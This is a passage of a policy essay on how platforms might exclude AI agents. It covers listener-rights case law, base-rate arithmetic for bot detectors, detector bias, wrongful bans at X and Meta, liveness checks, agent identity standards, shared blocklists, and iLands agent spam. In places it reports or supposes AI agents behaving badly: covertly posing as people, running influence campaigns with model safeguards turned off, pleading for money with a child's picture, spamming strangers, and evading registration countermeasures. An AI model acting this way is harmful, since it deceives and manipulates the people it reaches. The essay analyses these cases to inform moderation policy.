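Someone who wants to hear from an AI agent can use the argument from Mandel's case against a state that blocks the agent, because the argument does not depend on the speaker having rights. The US Supreme Court had already applied it to printed matter in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that let the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court objected to the burden the law placed on the addressee.

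The strength of the argument depends on whether anyone wants to listen. Mandel's audience had invited him, and so had Farrakhan's and Rajavi's. A person who opens a chatbot to discuss tax policy has also chosen to listen, but a person who receives an unrequested reply from a covert persona never chose to hear from an agent and may believe they are talking to a neighbor. The argument therefore protects agents that people seek out much better than agents that contact people uninvited. It also gives platforms a reason to let users choose whether to see agents' replies. A government that required people to apply in writing to hear from agents would repeat the mistake in *Lamont*, but an ordinary app setting does not require anyone to disclose their reading to the state.

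Courts have disagreed about how well other ways of communicating replace a speaker's presence. The Court of Appeal thought Farrakhan lost little because he could speak to Britain from abroad, whereas the US Supreme Court saw separate value in being able to question a speaker. How much readers lose when an agent is barred depends on what the agent does. They lose almost nothing if it only publishes essays, since its operator can post them under their own name, but finished text is a poor replacement for an agent that answers each reader's questions.

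### Ownership as a ground

The RT and TikTok cases are precedents for excluding a speaker without judging every statement it makes. A platform could bar agents whose operators a hostile government controls, much as the EU barred RT. Such a rule has a clear target, and an operator can escape it by becoming independent. But the Asylum and Immigration Tribunal required evidence about Wilders's own conduct, and even the General Court considered RT's broadcasts as well as its ownership. A rule based only on control would also bar a state-run agent that only announces train delays, which poses little influence risk.

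The owner who matters is usually the operator, because the operator gives the agent its instructions. Suppose a newspaper run by Chinese exiles uses an openly published DeepSeek model, running on its own servers, to answer readers' questions. The model may carry biases from its training, which a platform can test for, but neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government controls the newspaper's instructions to the agent. A rule based on the model provider's nationality would exclude the exiles but admit a Chinese state agency that used an American model.

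### Borders, persons and the state

Much of the courts' deference in the entry cases rests on a state's power to decide which foreigners to admit. Courts also trust a minister partly because voters can remove the government. A platform has no comparable claim to deference because it controls no border and its executives are unelected, so its prediction about an agent deserves only as much trust as the evidence behind it.

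Constitutional rights also restrain governments more than companies. The First Amendment would limit a federal ban on an AI agent, but it does not require X to host one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feed as constitutionally protected expression. An operator barred by a private platform therefore usually cannot rely on the listeners' rights argued in *Mandel* and has to use the platform's own terms or ordinary legislation.

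Entry bans also concern one identifiable person. Officials could study Farrakhan's record over fifteen years, ask for his signed promise and consider a visit of seven days. An agent's record is less informative because its operator can change or copy the agent, and any promise has to come from the operator. The tribunal pointed out that Britain could admit Wilders and remove him later if necessary. That approach is useful for agents too, but it assumes that officials can act before much harm is done. A daily cap on a new agent's conversations would give a platform time to act.

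## Wrongful bans and the arithmetic of rare offenders

British officials reviewed one man's record when they excluded Louis Farrakhan, but a platform has to find manipulative agents among millions of accounts, using software that makes mistakes. If such agents are rare, most of the accounts that even good software flags will have done nothing wrong.

### Why a good detector can ban mostly the wrong accounts

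Three numbers determine what share of a platform's bans are correct:

- the detection rate *s*, the share of offending accounts that the detector flags
- the false-positive rate *f*, the share of innocent accounts that it also flags
- the base rate *p*, the share of all accounts that really offend

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really offend:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

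Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and manipulative agents run 50,000 of them, or 0.05%. Its detector catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It therefore flags 45,000 manipulative accounts and about 999,500 innocent ones, a precision of just over 4%. If the platform banned every flagged account, it would remove about 22 innocent accounts for each manipulative one.

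A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, because it classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly. Software that never flagged any account would be 99.95% accurate.

Catching more offenders barely improves precision. Even a detector that caught every manipulative agent would have a precision under 5% if it still flagged 1% of innocent accounts. To reach 90% precision while catching 45,000 agents, the platform could wrongly flag at most 5,000 accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.005%, or one innocent account in 20,000.

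Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting network intruders and argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate must be.

The same detector would work well if offenders were common. Researchers have often used Botometer to score Twitter accounts. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), one of its scores is based on the assumption that about half of the accounts it examines are bots, and another on the assumption that 15% are. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a platform where about 5% of accounts seem to have been abusive in some way, and says that accounts linked to child sexual abuse are probably far rarer. The table shows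 the example detector's results at each of these base rates.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (one Botometer score) | 99% |
| 15% (another Botometer score) | 94% |
| 5% (abusive accounts of all kinds) | 83% |
| 0.05% (the invented example) | 4% |

A platform rarely knows its base rate. The Botometer paper points out that researchers who expect many bots choose a low threshold and then find many bots. A platform can estimate its precision without knowing the base rate by investigating a random sample of the accounts it has flagged. A few hundred careful investigations would easily distinguish a precision of 4% from one of 90%. But the investigators must be able to establish whether each flag was correct, which is harder for manipulation than for automation.

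### How sure a platform should be before it acts

Let *q* be the probability that the ground for exclusion really applies to a particular account. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly banning an innocent account, and C2 the cost of leaving an offender in place. Banning the account has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)·C1, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *q*·C2. The platform should therefore exclude the account only when

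q > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful ban and a missed offender are equally bad, the threshold for banning an agent is a 50% probability that it is an offender. The threshold rises to 90% if a wrongful ban is nine times as bad, and falls to 10% if a missed offender is nine times as bad, as it might be for an agent that urges people to commit violence.

A milder measure usually lowers the bar because it does less damage to an innocent user. It may also prevent less harm, so C2 has to be the harm that the particular measure would prevent. These figures are invented:

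| Measure | C1 | C2 | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| One-week suspension | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Cap on messages to strangers until someone reviews the account | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |

In the earlier example, an account with only a flag against it has a 4.3% probability of being an offender. That justifies the cap but nothing more severe. Capping every flagged account would do about 200,000 units of harm to innocent users and prevent 225,000. Banning them all would do about 90 million units of harm to innocent users and prevent 450,000.

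Detectors usually give each account a score, and a platform acts on every account above a threshold. Even if 90% of those accounts are offenders, the ones just above the threshold may be as likely to be innocent as guilty. The platform should assess those accounts separately, for instance by sending them to a human reviewer.

The rule also does not specify who should estimate the harm from each kind of error. Most of the harm from a wrongful ban falls on the user, while most of that from a missed agent falls on the people it deceives. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore get both estimates wrong and is likely to undervalue small accounts that bring in little advertising revenue.

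A person whose post is mistakenly labeled as AI-generated keeps their account but may lose credibility. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was testing automatic labels for posts that may be AI-generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that admissions officers at a US master's program gave lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-written. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had probably written them.

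### Two judgments in a row

A rule against manipulative agents requires a platform to judge whether an account is an agent and whether it manipulates people. Suppose the platform's 100 million accounts include 2 million agents, of which 50,000 are manipulative. A detector for automation catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 1.8 million agents and 980,000 people, and only 45,000 of these accounts are manipulative agents. If the platform treated every flagged account as manipulative, it would be right about 1.6% of the time.

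Ng's doctoral thesis, *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (2026), argues that bots are varied and not inherently malicious. Her simulations suggest that well-designed bots can limit the spread of false information. She also found that bots and humans use similar levels of moral and emotional language, so heated wording is poor evidence of automation. Coordination between accounts was better at distinguishing bots from humans.

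Suppose the platform runs a second detector on the flagged accounts. It catches 90% of manipulative agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That leaves 40,500 manipulative agents, 87,750 harmless agents and 49,000 people still flagged. Precision rises to 23%, but the share of manipulative agents caught falls from 90% to 81%, because an agent escapes if either detector misses it.

The improvement depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. A campaigner who posts the same urgent appeal dozens of times a day might look both automated and manipulative. If the second detector also flags half of the people the first wrongly flagged, 490,000 people remain on the list and precision drops below 7%. Platforms should therefore use different kinds of evidence for the two judgments, such as technical traces for automation and transcripts for manipulation.

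A platform could also prohibit manipulative techniques regardless of who uses them. It would then not have to prove that an account is an agent, and mistaking a person for an agent could not by itself lead to a wrongful ban.

### What detectors can do with short posts

Many tools for spotting AI-written text give each token (a word or part of a word) a score and average the results. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so a short human post is more likely to be wrongly flagged by chance. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives a formula for this effect. If human text has the same average score at every length, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts will flag 5% of those half as long and 12% of those a quarter as long.

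They then tested three detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. For one detector, Binoculars, a threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token human texts flagged 29% of ten-token human texts. The other two detectors flagged few short human texts at thresholds set for long texts, because shorter human texts tended to score lower. But they caught less than 4% of ten-token AI-written texts, even with thresholds set for that length.

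Setting a separate threshold for each text length kept false positives at about 5%, but it did not make short texts more informative. Binoculars caught 59% of AI texts at 200 tokens and 11% at ten. If one in fifty ten-token posts came from an agent, only about 4% of the posts Binoculars flagged would be AI-written. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no result when a text is too short, and that nobody make a decision about an individual based only on a short-text detector.

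Detectors also perform worse outside the data their developers used. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on human and AI-written messages from Reddit and Telegram. Their measure was the chance that a detector scores a random AI message higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their best detector reached 0.97 on their own test data, but on posts by real Twitter bots that had revealed themselves, none of their detectors did better than 0.72, and existing detectors reached only 0.54 to 0.62. Even 0.97 would not guarantee the false-positive rate of 0.005% that the platform in the example needs.

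Such gaps arise partly because researchers often compare bots with randomly chosen users. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing them with people who post as often as bots do but show no sign of coordination. These are the users a platform is most likely to ban by mistake, so a test that leaves them out will make the detector look safer than it is.

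More data per account helps. Ng found that an account's classification can flip between bot and human when there is little data, and considers about 20 posts or ten days of activity a reasonable minimum for a stable result. A platform that wants to stop an agent before it has spoken to anyone can't wait for that much data, which is another reason to start new agents with a cap on conversations.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

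A false-positive rate averaged over all users can hide a much higher rate for some of them. In a 2023 test, one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-exam essays by Chinese students as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The researchers attributed this to detectors treating simple, predictable vocabulary as a sign of AI.

More recent results vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the study treated as human-written because of their date, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After professional editors revised each manuscript, the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32% for one detector and fell from 17% to 8% for another, although the authors and content had not changed.

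Binoculars was the detector that flagged almost none of these manuscripts. It did much worse in Janga and Zhan's test. A different threshold may partly explain this, but text length probably matters too, since half of Park and colleagues' manuscripts had more than about 950 words. A platform that chose Binoculars because of the manuscript results could still wrongly flag many short posts.

Isley and colleagues provide the best evidence in favor of detectors. They ran GPTZero, a commercial tool, on almost 7,500 applications from 2020 to 2025. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and they found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. GPTZero probably missed a good deal of AI writing as a result. Detection was also much easier than it would be on a social network, because the essays were 250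 to 500 words long and AI use was common. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as mainly AI-written.

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested an AI-text detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. After adjusting for features such as post length, the researchers estimated that the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums, and 50% higher when they cut all posts to 300 words. The study is weak evidence about current tools because the detector was designed for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the researchers inferred who was autistic from where people posted. But it shows why a platform should check error rates for separate groups.

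Such errors can also grow when a system learns from accounts it has labeled itself. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that such a system may train on its own false positives and suppress legitimate minority voices. The paper recommends sending uncertain cases to people instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

### Errors at X and Meta

In March 2026, X users complained of a wave of suspensions for "inauthentic behaviors." Some said they had barely posted and used their accounts mainly for bookmarks and likes. X's Nikita Bier said that a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of those affected (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

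If that is right, most of the harm from this particular bug was temporary. But we can't tell how many people remained locked out without knowing how many accounts the bug hit. If it hit 200,000, for example, 2,000 were still suspended. The bug also cannot explain every complaint. One user said X had suspended their account, which had 249,000 followers, for more than four months. Others said X rejected their appeals within seconds.

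Similar complaints followed in May, when X blocked some very active users from posting or replying and told them that their requests looked automated (Cubbins, 2026). In September, another wave of suspensions in Japan seemed to hit many accounts that people use to trade merchandise (Funaki, 2026, *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*). X later lifted some of the suspensions but did not announce a cause. A spam filter may mistake people who post often and repetitively for bots, though we can't tell from these reports how often that happens.

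Meta announced in March that it would use AI more to judge accounts and handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays several cases from a New York Times investigation. In one, Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers after Meta accused them of fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

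Meta banned the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organization in New York, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken the accounts over. Its system may therefore have identified the material correctly but attributed it to the wrong person. The same could happen to an AI agent's operator if someone steals the agent's login.

Meta says its older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Both improvements are worthwhile, but they would do little to make a rule against rare offenders more accurate. If the detector in the first example improved that much, with "mistakes" meaning wrongful flags, its precision would rise from 4.3% to 5.4%. Without Meta's error rates, outsiders can't tell how many wrongful bans remain.

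These cases involved spam, fraud and child safety rules, and the known victims of wrongful bans were people. They are still relevant to barring agents, because a platform that searches for covert agents will run similar software on its human users.

### The offenders that platforms miss

A platform could avoid all wrongful bans by banning nobody, so its wrongful-ban rate means little unless we also know how many offenders it leaves in place. Outsiders usually can't measure that number because they don't know which accounts are fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, gets around this by buying fake engagement and watching what happens to the accounts that deliver it.

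In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) describe the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. They identified 30,011 fake accounts on seven platforms and checked whether the accounts still existed five weeks after each purchase.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed |
|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% |
| X | 82% |
| YouTube | 55% |
| Bluesky | 55% |
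| Facebook | 39% |
| Instagram | 22% |
| TikTok | 4% |

The average of these rates is 50.4%, up from 13% in the 2024 round. It gives each platform equal weight, so it does not mean that the platforms removed half of the 30,011 accounts. VKontakte, a Russian network, left fake engagement in place after removing the accounts behind it, so its high score overstates how well it protected readers.

The test measures only the detection rate *s*, so a platform could do well by banning aggressively, even if it removed many innocent accounts. X had the second-highest removal rate, and its wave of wrongful suspensions came a few months later. This is consistent with a company accepting more false positives to catch more fakes, but the bug is enough to explain at least part of the wave.

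These accounts mostly supplied likes, views, shares and comments, and the researchers used them only on non-political posts. Agents that hold convincing conversations may be harder to find. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) found that none of eight platforms stopped the study's AI-powered test bots, even though all had rules about bots. Platforms therefore make both kinds of error at once, and they can't assume that stricter enforcement against ordinary users will catch the agents they are most worried about.

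### Asking an account to prove that a human runs it

A platform can challenge a flagged account instead of banning it. Hutchinson reported that X introduced a liveness check in October that lets the user of a flagged account submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. X also plans to add a less intrusive option, waving a hand in front of the camera.

A challenge can reduce wrongful bans because most people flagged by mistake can clear themselves. In the example with two million agents, the automation detector flagged 980,000 people and 1.8 million agents. Suppose 98% of those people pass the challenge and 70% of those agents fail it. That leaves 19,600 people and 1.26 million agents flagged, so the platform would be right about automation in more than 98% of the remaining cases.

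Yet only 31,500 of those agents are manipulative, so anyone who treated a failed check as evidence of manipulation would be right about 2.5% of the time. Passing does not clear an account either, because the person who passes may be operating a deceptive agent, as with Reddit's human check.

Some people will not or cannot complete the check. A Japanese blogger who writes as Spiegel had to sign in again after changing a browser setting, and X told them to continue in its phone app, which they had never installed. They tried the app on a tablet, but it required biometric verification and they gave up. They can still read some public posts, but they can't sign in, even to delete their account. X's records may not distinguish a person who declines the check from a bot that fails it.

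Others have faces that the software handles badly. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes acid attack survivors in India who could not open bank accounts online because they could not blink for the camera. In April 2025, India's Supreme Court ordered the central bank to require alternatives. In a survey of 60 adults with facial differences, 46% of those who had tried face checks in secure apps said the checks worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot give a reliable failure rate for any product.

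Che also cites a laboratory false-rejection rate of 0.14% for one commercial product, but gives no separate figure for people with facial differences. At that rate, the check would reject about 1,400 of the 980,000 people in the example. If another 5% gave up or refused, the platform would lose 49,000 more, almost as many as there are manipulative agents. A platform that tests only the accuracy of its camera software would miss most of these losses.

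X could reduce that harm by offering a way to verify that requires neither a face scan nor a phone app, and by letting people who decline keep reading and delete their accounts. It also needs a way for declared bots to stay, since their operators have admitted that software runs them. Hutchinson notes that X has launched its own bot accounts powered by Grok.

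## Which agent is banned: identity, registries and shared blocklists

An operator can restart a banned agent with a new name, new instructions, an empty memory or another company's model. A platform therefore has to decide which part of the agent to ban and how to recognize that part when it returns.

### When an agent is still the same agent

The campaign agent that tried to frighten hesitant voters might consist of an account, written instructions, a memory of past conversations and a model. If its operator moves everything else to a new account, voters will receive the same messages under another name, so the ban should cover the new account too. If the operator keeps the account but removes the instruction to frighten people, the cause of the misconduct may be gone. A new model with the old instructions might refuse them or carry them out more skillfully, so the platform should test it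 before lifting the ban. Erasing the memory makes little difference unless the agent had stored which scare stories worked, and on whom.

For the purposes of a ban, two agents are the same if whatever produced the misconduct is present in both. By this test, a platform that catches one of a hundred copies with identical instructions has good reason to exclude the other ninety-nine. But platforms rarely see an agent's instructions or memories, only its accounts and posts, so they have to choose among four targets for a ban.

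| Target | How easily an operator replaces it | Who else a ban hits |
|---|---|---|
| Account | In minutes, for the price of a registration | The rightful owner, if someone stole the account |
| Agent instance (one running copy) | By restarting it | Usually nobody |
| Operator | With difficulty, through a front person or company | The operator's harmless agents and their users |
| Model or provider | Often by changing a setting | Every other operator that relies on it |

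Even the narrowest bans are hard to apply to stolen accounts. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes an October spam attack that used compromised accounts on TechHub, a Mastodon server. The administrators could not simply ban all the accounts, because they belonged to legitimate users.

Banning a model can miss the cause of the problem. In September, The New York Times reported on influence campaigns in which agents using Chinese models handled every stage, from creating fake accounts to coordinating their messages. According to a passage that JamesWNeal (2026) quoted on Mastodon, US officials said the operators had in most cases turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. Other operators may run the same models with the safeguards on. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a fingerprint of a model's weights as only a "partial identifier," because every agent using the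 same release shares it.

The operator is usually the best target because it can't easily replace itself. But it is also the hardest to identify, and banning it can block useful agents, such as a translation agent run by a newspaper whose marketing agent sends spam. A proportionate rule would first exclude the offending agent and all its copies, then extend the ban to the operator after repeated or clearly deliberate misconduct.

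### Signed requests

Websites have traditionally recognized bots by the name a program gives itself, which anyone can copy, or by its numerical internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would give them something more reliable. The September draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. It works as follows:

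1. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds the web address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks it against the signature. It can store the key for later requests.
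4. The website treats the web address as the agent's identity, and can limit, admit or block whatever arrives under it.

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign. The signature doesn't have to cover the text of a post, because the draft makes signing the message body optional.

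How precisely a website can block an agent also depends on the agent's provider. If a provider signs for all its customers under one address, a website that blocks one abusive customer's agent also blocks every other customer's. The draft recommends that makers use separate keys and addresses for agents they want websites to tell apart.

An operator can abandon an address and start again under another one. The draft is not designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to help honest clients that want websites to recognize them. Signed requests are therefore better for admitting trusted agents, which have a reason to keep their addresses, than for keeping out banned ones. A platform can make starting over less attractive by giving every unknown address the low limits it gives a new agent.

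If someone steals an agent's key, the provider can remove it from the published address, but the draft has no method for revoking it everywhere at once. A website that stored the key may accept it until the stored copy expires, which takes a day under the draft's example settings. Because removal is up to the agent's provider, it protects the agent from impostors but doesn't help a platform that wants a manipulative agent gone. The platform can block the address on its own site, but the protocol gives it no way to tell other sites what it thinks of the agent.

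Adoption of request signing remained partial in late 2026. Of the products in Staufer and colleagues' index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests at the end of 2025. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, aimed to submit the specifications for approval by April 30, 2026, but the September text is still a draft. Cloudflare already checks signatures, but most web requests carry none. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a bot or has something to hide.

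The IETF's companion draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a card on which a provider can state an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Such a card could help a website interpret an unfamiliar address, but propagandists can also fill one in.

Operators may also gain nothing by declaring their agents. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email signed by an AI agent, in which the sender complains that websites turn away bots that identify themselves just as they do bots that hide. The sender's account is unverified, but a website that treats both alike gives operators the same reason to hide their agents as a total ban on automation would.

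### Identifiers and delegation

Signed requests identify a service, but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying single instances, such as one chat session. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also gives access to information about other aircraft of that type. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that a unique identifier could link an agent's action to its user, its developers and the company that deployed it.

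With such an ID, someone could stop a faulty copy and leave the rest running, much as an operating system can stop one program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes this comparison but warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. A ban on one chat session also ends when the session does, unless the ID is linked to something more durable, such as the operator.

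*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which single out an agent within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. A platform can enforce its own ban with a local identifier but needs a global one to share the ban with other platforms. A global identifier could also let companies track someone's personal agent from a health forum to a shop.

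A delegation credential ties an agent to the person or organization it acts for. The person signs in to an identity service and approves a digital statement that the agent may do certain things for a certain time, such as post from one account until Friday. The platform checks the statement before it accepts a post. The person can revoke the permission early, but this works only if the platform checks whether the credential is still valid. The platform can also stop accepting credentials from a person whose agents keep breaking its rules.

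### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential, such as World ID, certifies that its holder is a real and distinct person. In the more private designs, an issuer checks each person once, for instance with an iris scan or a passport, and gives them a single credential. The holder then has one pseudonym per platform, different on each. If a platform bans that pseudonym, the person can't simply open another account there.

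This would make it much harder for one operator to run 200 accounts. The operator could still rent other people's credentials.

People lose some privacy to the issuer, which has to examine their bodies or identity papers. If it keeps records, a thief or a government may obtain them. Users also lose some freedom on platforms, since someone who keeps one account for work and another for discussing an illness would have to rely on the platform to allow both and keep them separate. Wrongful bans would also do more harm, because an innocent person could not start again.

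| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | A key holder for a known address signed it | Who operates the agent |
| Instance ID | Which running copy acted, if the ID is genuine | Whether identical copies are running elsewhere |
| Delegation credential | A particular person or organization authorized the agent | Whether that party is honest |
| Personhood credential | A distinct human obtained the credential | Who or what writes the posts |

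None of the checks in the table measures influence, so the campaign agent could pass them all and still frighten voters. Harper writes in *Bulletin live*, the page of a message board for AI agents, that a verified host "records who runs an agent, not how that agent behaves."

### Excluding a sender from a network

No company can ban a sender from email as a whole, so mail services rely on shared blocklists. A list's maintainer collects the internet addresses and domain names of servers that send spam. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender and can reject the message if it finds a match. The mail services do the blocking, not the maintainer, but so many of them consult lists from one organization, Spamhaus, that a listing there can cut a sender off from much of the network.

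Blocklist maintainers rely on their own monitoring and on reports from others. Trend Micro evaluates nominations to its *global blocked list* before adding a server, but accepts no obligation to report on its progress. Maintainers may remove a sender without a request once the spam has stopped for long enough. For other entries, the server's owner has to ask for removal and show that it has fixed the cause.

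A broad listing can put pressure on a company that ignores abuse, but it also harms the company's customers. In 2001 a Spamhaus researcher blocked a domain that Telecom Italia used for all its business customers. Grosjean (2021) recalls in *The day I blocked a nation from sending email…* that nobody wanted to fix the problem until a government official complained that he couldn't email his mistress. A narrow listing may do little to stop abuse. The security company Mimecast linked 442 domains to a single email outreach service (*Agentic AI in Lead Generation*), so blocking one of them would have accomplished little.

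Mastodon has no central owner either. An administrator who objects to an account on another server can limit it, which hides its posts from people who don't follow it, or suspend it, which removes it from the administrator's own server. The administrator can also limit or suspend a whole server. Suspending a server breaks every connection between its members and those on the administrator's server, including connections between people who have done nothing wrong, but the suspended server's members can still talk to the rest of the network.

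Bluesky leaves more of the choice to users. Anyone can run a labeling service that marks accounts or posts, for example as spam. Users choose which services to follow, and whether a label should hide a post, put a warning on it or do nothing. The company still removes accounts that break its own rules. An independent labeler's mistake affects only the people who chose that labeler, and they can correct it by changing a setting. This system suits disputed judgments such as "manipulative," but it gives weaker protection against an agent that seeks out lonely or trusting people, because they may never have heard of labeling services.

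### iLands and the sign-up waves

iLands is a platform on which people create AI agents that look for paid work. According to Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, the agents can have their own email addresses, research the web and contact strangers. By September 2026 they were writing to journalists, lawyers and academics with offers such as a $20 fact check. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler and Maiberg (2026), for *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that he had received about 40 emails in a week. The writer Ernie Smith counted more than a dozen in three days, all from one domain, in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026).

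*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes AI agents that asked for money to pay for the computing they ran on. One, called Yun, wrote that every action drained its budget, and its profile picture appeared to show a child. If manipulation is understood as a form of pressure, the picture and the plea could count as manipulation, but Yun disclosed that it was an AI.

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologized to Sebo and said a review had found no "platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company added an unsubscribe option and said it was still working on rate limits and on stopping several agents from contacting the same person.

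If Tang's account is right, banning individual agents would miss much of the problem. Forty agents could each write to Sebo once without any of them looking like a spammer. Only iLands could see and cap the total, so the company should be responsible for that total even if no employee chose a recipient. A mail service could block the company's domain, but that would also block messages people wanted. It would not affect the more than 700 iLands agents that, according to the company, had their own accounts on X.

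Volunteer-run social networks were meanwhile dealing with waves of automated registrations. On August 30, Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups by AI bots at datasci.social, a Mastodon server, had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server added the rule "Only human users," though Szell expected the bots to ignore it. In September, IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, began collecting advice on one set of bulk registrations in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026). Whoever was responsible changed methods several times in a few days and quickly got past each countermeasure.

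Spiegel, the Japanese blogger, reports that when servers required an administrator to approve each new member, fake applications piled up and buried the genuine ones. Spiegel also quotes Mastodon's engineers warning that a fix might break registration through existing apps. On September 21, the administrator of mastodon.uno (2026) wrote that another Italian server, poliverso.org, had repeatedly gone offline under an attack by "AI bots."

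Krebs on Security (2023) reported that registrations at Mastodon's largest server jumped from about three a minute to 900 during a wave of cryptocurrency spam in 2023. That volume does not show that AI agents were behind the sign-ups.

The iLands emails and the sign-up waves overlapped in time, but there is no good evidence that they were connected. The moderator of The Wandering Shop (2026), another Mastodon server, wrote that a report of sign-up spam had led to Smith's article on iLands, without showing that the same agents were involved. IFTAS classes the registrations as bulk account creation by AI agents, but names no culprit and doesn't mention iLands. The iLands agents also gave their names and wrote from the company's domain, whereas the sign-up operation kept changing to get past blocks. An administrator who blocked iLands because of the sign-ups would be guessing. Such guesses can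 hurt bystanders, since Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global* reports that spammers in an earlier wave wrote posts to frame a particular user.

At least one agent has withdrawn from a server because of its rules. The Welsh server toot.wales charges AI agents $100 to process an account and $10 per email, and requires a human owner to take responsibility for them. jaz (2026), who helps run the server, posted an email in which an agent called Arkady apologized for registering before reading the policy, explained that it could not meet the terms and asked for its account to be deleted. The rule worked without detection software, but only because this agent was willing to obey it.

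### What shared lists gain and what they cost

Small servers have good reasons to want help. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse News*, reports on an IFTAS survey of more than 400 servers, which hold about a third of all known accounts on Mastodon and connected services. Sixty percent wanted to hand over bot and spam defense to shared services. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% relied entirely on volunteer moderators, and about four in ten respondents had recently burned out or come close. Software makers are responding, and Hof reports that PeerTube, a video service on the same network, now lets administrators subscribe to shared blocklists.

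Sharing blocklists also helps against operators who move from server to server. Since September 2025, IFTAS has tracked a propaganda network described in *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services*. By May 2026 the network had created more than 2,500 accounts on 180 Mastodon servers. IFTAS reported each account it found, but only about 60% had been suspended. It estimated that its shared list would silence or suspend most of the rest. In November the network began creating its accounts on services that use Bluesky's protocol instead, according to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026). A list that covers only Mastodon would not block those accounts.

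A shared blocklist spreads one maintainer's error to every subscriber. Suppose 400 servers each judge 1,000 innocent senders and wrongly block 2% of them. If the servers judge independently, an average sender loses access to eight servers and keeps the other 392. If all 400 copy one list with the same error rate, the total is still 8,000 wrongful blocks, but they all fall on 20 senders, who lose access to every server.

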